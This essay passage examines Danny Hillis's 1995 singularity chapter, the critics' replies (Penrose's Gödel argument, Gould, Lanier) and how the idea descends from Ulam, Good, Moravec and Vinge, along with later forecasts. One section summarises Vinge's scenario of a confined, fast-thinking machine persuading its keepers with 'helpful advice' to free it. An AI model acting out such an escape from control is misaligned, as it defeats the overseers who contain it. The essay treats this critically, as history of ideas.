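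This is good evidence for Dennett's view, since a new, highly parallel architecture opened up a region that the old one could hardly reach. But the new architecture was a software design, and it ran on parallel chips that were developed largely because of video games. It is also harder to divide the credit between computing power and algorithms, because the better algorithm helped much less on a small computer.

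Schank's emphasis on knowing what to do with a computer has held up better than his dismissal of speed. The people who used AlphaEvolve, for instance, spent months working out what to ask it for. Predicting text was one answer to the question of what to do with a computer, and researchers took decades to discover how much they could get from it.

### Penrose and the limits of computation

Penrose rejects thinking machines more directly than any other contributor. He doesn't comment on Hillis, but in his comments on Dennett he mentions the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast that computers would reach the human level within about thirty-five years and then quickly surpass it. Penrose rejects the forecast's underlying assumption that thinking is computation, though he doesn't dispute the date.

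Penrose separates his position from that of the philosopher John Searle, who accepts that a computer might simulate a mind perfectly but denies that the simulation would be aware of anything. Searle's view is compatible with the singularity, since a machine could transform the world without feeling anything. Penrose goes further and claims that conscious thought is noncomputable, meaning that no computer program could reproduce it, however fast the machine. On his view, a robot controlled entirely by computation would not even behave convincingly as if it were conscious.

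Penrose's main argument comes from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of rules *F* for proving statements of arithmetic that is precise enough for a computer to check the proofs. Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*". If the rules in *F* never lead to a contradiction, then *F* cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true. Anyone who trusts *F* should therefore accept *G*, and so knows something that *F* cannot prove. If *F* captured everything human mathematicians could ever come to see, they would trust *F*, see that *G* was true, and so see something that *F* did not capture. Penrose concludes that no set of rules, and hence no program, captures mathematical understanding.

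Minsky's reply is the best in the book. The problems in question are unsolvable only in the sense that no program can solve them all and never be wrong. Human mathematicians are sometimes wrong, so a program would only need to guess as well as they do. Penrose's argument requires mathematicians to know that *F* is free of contradictions. If *F* described a real person's mind, it would be enormously complicated and probably contain mistakes, and that person could not vouch for it. Penrose says he has extended the argument to programs that learn from experience, but those programs can also be wrong.

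Hillis's reply is livelier but less careful. He says that Penrose tells "a fundamentally wrong story" and makes the classic mistake of putting humans at the centre of the universe. He compares Penrose to the vitalists, who could not imagine how chemistry produced life and so added a vital principle. Hillis thinks human intelligence is hard to explain because it is very complicated, and sees no reason to connect it with noncomputable things. Hillis is probably right, but he reduces Penrose's case to a failure of imagination and never addresses the argument from Gödel.

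Dennett thinks Penrose unintentionally supports artificial intelligence. Penrose wanted to refute it and found that he would need a revolution in physics to do so, which Dennett takes as a sign that artificial intelligence is a conservative extension of existing science. Penrose does propose one. He suspects that a noncomputable process occurs where quantum events become large enough to observe, and that the brain may use this process through microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

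Dennett accepts Penrose's claim about microtubules for the sake of argument and asks what they would do for the brain. He wants to see a design that could use quantum effects to produce thought. This is a fair demand, but he asks about a "quantum computer", and Penrose says that quantum computers perform only ordinary computable operations and would not explain consciousness either.

Three more of the commenters on Hillis attack Penrose. Varela agrees with him that the mind is not computational but sees no evidence for the jump to quantum physics, and thinks Penrose has forgotten the body. Gell-Mann expects self-awareness to emerge from biology without special physics, and does not think it impossible in principle that people will someday make computers with a reasonable degree of it. Schank calls Penrose's book outrageous, but mistakenly describes the argument from Gödel's theorem as being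 about how many computations a machine can make in a given time. The theorem sets a limit that no amount of speed would remove.

Programs now prove new theorems, the activity on which Penrose based his argument. This doesn't strictly refute him, since a program could prove many theorems and still miss something a person would see. But he meant his claim about behaviour to have visible consequences, and these have become much harder to find.

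### What comes after people

Stephen Jay Gould's chapter contradicts Hillis's picture of history, in which matter organises itself into ever higher forms and thinking machines come next. Gould says, "There is no progress in evolution." All life was single-celled for five-sixths of its history, and he thinks the most common level of complexity has never changed. In Edge's *The Pattern of Life's History*, he adds that mass extinctions are largely random, so success under ordinary conditions does not determine which groups survive in the long run.

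Gould explained in *Full House* (1996) how complex creatures can appear without any drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could spread only towards greater complexity. The simplest mathematical model of this is a random walk that starts beside a wall, with distance from the wall representing complexity. The typical distance grows with the square root of time, so doubling it takes four times as long. Chance alone can therefore produce some complexity, but in this model the increase slows down instead of speeding up as Hillis's argument requires.

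The objection weakens Hillis's use of the past as evidence about the future. It matters much less for his plan to build a machine, because he directs his programs' evolution by choosing what they must do to survive.

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer takes the opposite view from Gould. He thinks that matter has a general tendency to organise itself, and that humans are "just a passing phase". He admits that nobody has put this tendency into mathematical form or derived it from first principles. His forecast is more specific than Hillis's. By 2025, he says, computers will probably have more raw processing power than a human brain, and within a hundred years the world will contain superintelligent beings, both artificial ones and genetically altered humans. He says that imagining that world is "like a dog trying to imagine general relativity".

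Farmer's prediction for 2025 was about right, though estimates of the brain's processing power differ by several orders of magnitude. A single high-end AI chip of that year performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is in the middle of the usual range of estimates. Farmer also says that evolution is accelerating. That claim and his description of a future that people cannot picture are closer to Hillis's singularity than anything the six commenters on Hillis say in their comments.

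Langton, one of the six, comes nearly as close in his own chapter. He says humanity is "at the end of one era of evolution and at the beginning of another", whether artificial life takes ten years to arrive or a thousand. If people build robots that can survive on their own and produce varied offspring, nobody will be able to predict what the robots' descendants will become or how they will treat ours. Hillis finds his forecast frightening and exciting but proposes no precautions, whereas Langton says there are quite a few issues to address before anyone starts such a process.

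## Where does the chapter stand in the early discussion of the singularity?

When Hillis said that the singularity was close, others had been discussing something like it for almost forty years. The word goes back at least to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

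Ulam gives no date and no cause except the acceleration, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines. He had just described von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science, so the conversation may have been about human interests as much as technology. He doesn't say who chose the word "singularity", although later writers usually credit von Neumann.

Both men knew the technical meaning of "essential singularity." Some mathematical singularities are points where a quantity goes to infinity, as in the faster of the two growth equations for Hillis's loop. An essential singularity is more erratic. The function e^(1/*z*) has one at *z* = 0. If *z* approaches zero through the positive numbers, the function goes to infinity. If *z* approaches through the negative numbers, the function goes to zero, and if *z* approaches through the imaginary numbers, the function keeps moving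 around a circle without settling. Someone who knows only that *z* is close to zero therefore knows almost nothing about the function's value. If Ulam meant the term literally, it describes an unforeseeable future better than a curve that goes to infinity does.

### Good, Moravec and Minsky

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of it, and his opening sentence says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build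 one in the twentieth century.

Good's loop starts only when a machine is better than people at design, so he had a reason to expect a sudden change. Hillis thought the loop had already started. His version is easier to check but gives less reason to expect any one moment to be special.

Hans Moravec based his forecast on the price of computing. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that his first article on the subject called for billions of dollars' worth of hardware to make perhaps one humanlike machine. In later versions he promised human competence within twenty years on computers costing millions. But researchers were moving from shared mainframes to small machines of their own, so each of them was using a less powerful computer. In *Mind Children* (1988) he therefore predicted humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, or 2028. He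 expected machines to replace people and did not mind. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec*, he describes a "postbiological" world whose human inhabitants have been "usurped by [their] own artificial progeny", and says this is not oblivion.

Hillis published his own essay that year, "Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior", with a fable about the origin of human intelligence. He retold it in December 2024 to the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)*. In the fable, monkeys copied each other's grunts, and the catchiest of these songs spread. The monkeys got better at telling the songs apart, the songs became more useful to them, and in time the songs turned into human culture. Hillis says he predicted that artificial intelligence might come about similarly, once people had built powerful enough machines and could "infect them with human culture",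 but he did not know then where they would get the culture.

This is his own account, given thirty-six years later, and people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. But training a language model on human writing is very close to what he describes, and much closer than the chapter's example of breeding a program from random instructions.

Minsky had also thought about machine successors, though his comment on Hillis doesn't mention them. In his *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he answers the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expects people to use nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, to replace their worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, and finally everything. He calculates that a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could copy a machine of a trillion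 parts in minutes. The same machines would take a little over a day to make as many parts as the brain has synapses, about a hundred trillion by his estimate. He predicts such construction machines "in the decades to come" but gives no date for the new minds.

Those minds could think a million times faster than people, so half a minute would seem to them like a year. Minsky asks how many such minds people should make and who should decide what they are like. He says little about danger, apart from advising care with anything that can reproduce itself.

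### Where Hillis got the word

Hillis uses the word "singularity" once in his narrative in *Close to the Singularity*, and he doesn't define it or name anyone who had used it before. The writer Stewart Brand, who knew Hillis well, identifies the source as Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had been using the idea in print since the early 1980s. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), Brand lists Hillis among the people who had adopted Vinge's term as shorthand for "impending technology acceleration and convergence".

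Brand is probably right about where Hillis picked up the term, though he doesn't say when. A character in Vinge's fiction calls the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down". Hillis similarly says that if he tries to extrapolate the trends, "there comes a point where something incomprehensible will happen." Hillis's and Vinge's circles also overlapped. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) cites "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", a workshop that Thinking Machines held in August 1992.

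The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist without a biological brain, but disagreed about how much computing power it would need. A few thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, in which case the gap between those computers and the brain could be as large as a factor of ten billion. Hillis, who was confident that the change would come within decades, therefore held the majority view among people his own company had brought together.

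### Hillis and Vinge compared

Vinge listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become conscious and superhuman, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might connect so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Hillis's two possibilities, intelligent machines and a global organism joined by telecommunications, roughly match the first two. Hillis had spent his career on machines, but Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Vinge said the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else.

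Vinge and Hillis differ about what counts as a singularity. Vinge requires superhuman intelligence, and says that without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Hillis requires only something incomprehensible and unlike anything before in human history. His version is closer to Ulam's and harder to prove wrong.

Unlike Hillis, Vinge also describes what people should see if no singularity is coming. In that case, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of anything so complex. Hillis made the same complaint about engineering and proposed simulated evolution as the solution. The speed of individual processors did level off around 2005, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers kept making computers faster by putting many processors side by side, as Hillis had done in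 the Connection Machine.

Vinge's forecast is more careful than Hillis's. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Hillis is much vaguer, saying "in our lifetimes", "early in the next century" and "over the next few decades".

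Hillis and Vinge differ most over danger. Hillis proposes no precautions, while Vinge asks whether people can prevent the singularity, contain it or at least survive it, and is mostly pessimistic. He argues that a ban would fail because automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that somebody else would go ahead. He thinks confinement would fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers could do a year's planning in about half a minute, and would eventually offer "helpful advice" that set it free. Minsky uses the same ratio of speeds to show how much his mind-children could accomplish. Vinge's last option is to build rules into the machine's mind, but he thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

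These arguments are not conclusive. A keeper can refuse to take advice, and governments have restricted some weapons that gave their owners an advantage. But Vinge at least says what could go wrong and which remedies he has considered. He hopes at most that people can choose the starting conditions, as with an avalanche they can set off but not steer. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would offer some clearly safer routes, but concludes only that it may give people more options.

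Vinge was still making his case for the singularity in 1995, the year *The Third Culture* came out. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) describes a talk Vinge gave to a computing society in San Diego that February, in which he answered Penrose's objection to thinking machines. Vinge said that if neurons use some unknown physics, engineers can learn to use it too. He said this might take extra decades, but they would then have to ask what to build five months later. Some of his admirers had formed a 2014 Club, named after the year they expected the singularity.

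Official forecasters were much more cautious. In 1996 the US Air Force published a 3,300-page study of what the world might be like in 2025. More than two hundred people took part directly, and the planners consulted two thousand over the Internet. Broderick points out that none of the study's six scenarios included a truly discontinuous technology.

### Brand, Joy and Lanier

Hillis did act on one part of his forecast, his complaint that people could no longer think past the year 2000. In the mid-1990s he proposed a mechanical clock that would run for 10,000 years, and Brand helped him start the Long Now Foundation to build it. Hillis told Ferriss that the clock shows arriving visitors when the last person came, and moves to the current time only when they wind it. The clock might get people to think further ahead, but it would not make an intelligent machine safe.

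Brand saw the singularity as part of the same problem. He wrote that the prospect alone changes how people behave, because those who think the future cannot be known a few decades ahead stop planning for it and start to admire haste. He assumed that humanity would somehow avoid the singularity, and recommended warning people early and starting to "build in correctives", which he did not specify.

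Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was more alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) says he began to worry in 1998 after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Joy had seen Hillis quoted in Kurzweil's new book: "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it." He flew to Los Angeles to ask Hillis about merging with robots over dinner. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

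This is much calmer than the chapter but does not necessarily contradict it. A change can be gradual for the people living through it and still be impossible to foresee a few decades earlier. Joy also reports only a sentence or so, in answer to a question about merging with machines, not about machines surpassing people.

However, the answer offers little reassurance. Joy argued that small, sensible steps can add up to great power and great danger. He thought people might come to depend on machines so much that they could no longer risk switching them off. He especially feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines because they could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also rejected Minsky's and Moravec's comforting metaphor, saying that the robots would "in no sense be our children". He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work.

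Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day. That is about twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months, so he was assuming that the existing trend would continue.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the idea in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay published by Edge. He doubted that faster hardware would produce better minds, because programmers did not write noticeably better software as computers improved. He also said that more than a decade of work on evolved programs had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. He thought evolution was very good at optimising but very poor at strategy. It produced excellent feet, fins and claws, but never a wheel, because it has great trouble moving away from a solution that is already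 fairly good.

Hillis had run into this problem in his sorting experiment, where populations got stuck until he let the tests evolve too. Lanier's criticism of evolved software held up for about twenty-five years. When the method came back in AlphaEvolve, a language model proposed the mutations, which gave the search some of the strategy Lanier said evolution lacked. Lanier was less right about hardware, since faster computers made the language model possible.

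Edge printed responses to Lanier from thirteen people, among them Brand, Dennett and Rodney Brooks. Hillis was not one of them.

### Hillis's later views

Hillis later took up the question of danger, which he had not addressed in 1995. In his 2019 talk on corporations and nation states as superhuman organisations, he described a different feedback loop from the one in the chapter. Corporations are very good at gathering resources, and they spend some of them on artificial intelligence, which helps them gather more. He said that people may already be living in a "runaway situation". A clerk could once ignore a foolish or unkind company policy, but software increasingly enforces the policy and leaves the clerk no choice.

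He proposed that people stop designing laws of robotics for hypothetical machines and instead work out how to build such laws into corporations, which "ought to be an easier job". An essay he contributed that year to *Possible Minds*, a collection edited by Brockman, makes a similar case about corporations and states.

The proposal has some merit, since legislators already regulate corporations. But Hillis had just argued that no individual can control something so complicated, and he did not explain why groups could. The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people had become healthier and safer since industrialisation, so the goals of large organisations need not conflict with theirs. Hillis replied that this depends on the balance of power, which technology may be tipping towards the corporations.

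By the time Hillis talked to Ferriss, language models were available. He called them "human intelligence on an artificial substrate" and said they still mostly imitated people but were just beginning to go further. He did not think this was the only possible form of artificial intelligence. He also said that Nvidia, which made similar chips for video games, had done what Thinking Machines set out to do, though it took thirty years.

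His description of language models was good in 2024 but is less adequate now. Companies also train models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and some of the resulting proofs do not imitate anything a person had written. These models still begin with human culture, as in his fable.

### The forecasts today

Good's deadline passed in 2000 and the 2014 Club's in 2014, but Moravec's 2028 and Vinge's 2030 are still ahead. Moravec's date is close to a current forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Legg gives a provisional 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI", roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026),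 asked about a harder milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, said 2047. Hillis was born in 1956, so "in our lifetimes" means until roughly 2040, which is after Legg's date and before both medians. None of these milestones is the singularity itself, which some people think has already begun. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, quote Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying so in July 2026 and argue that he is wrong. Altman also predicted that it would be "hugely positive", but nobody should be able to know that about a singularity in Hillis's sense.
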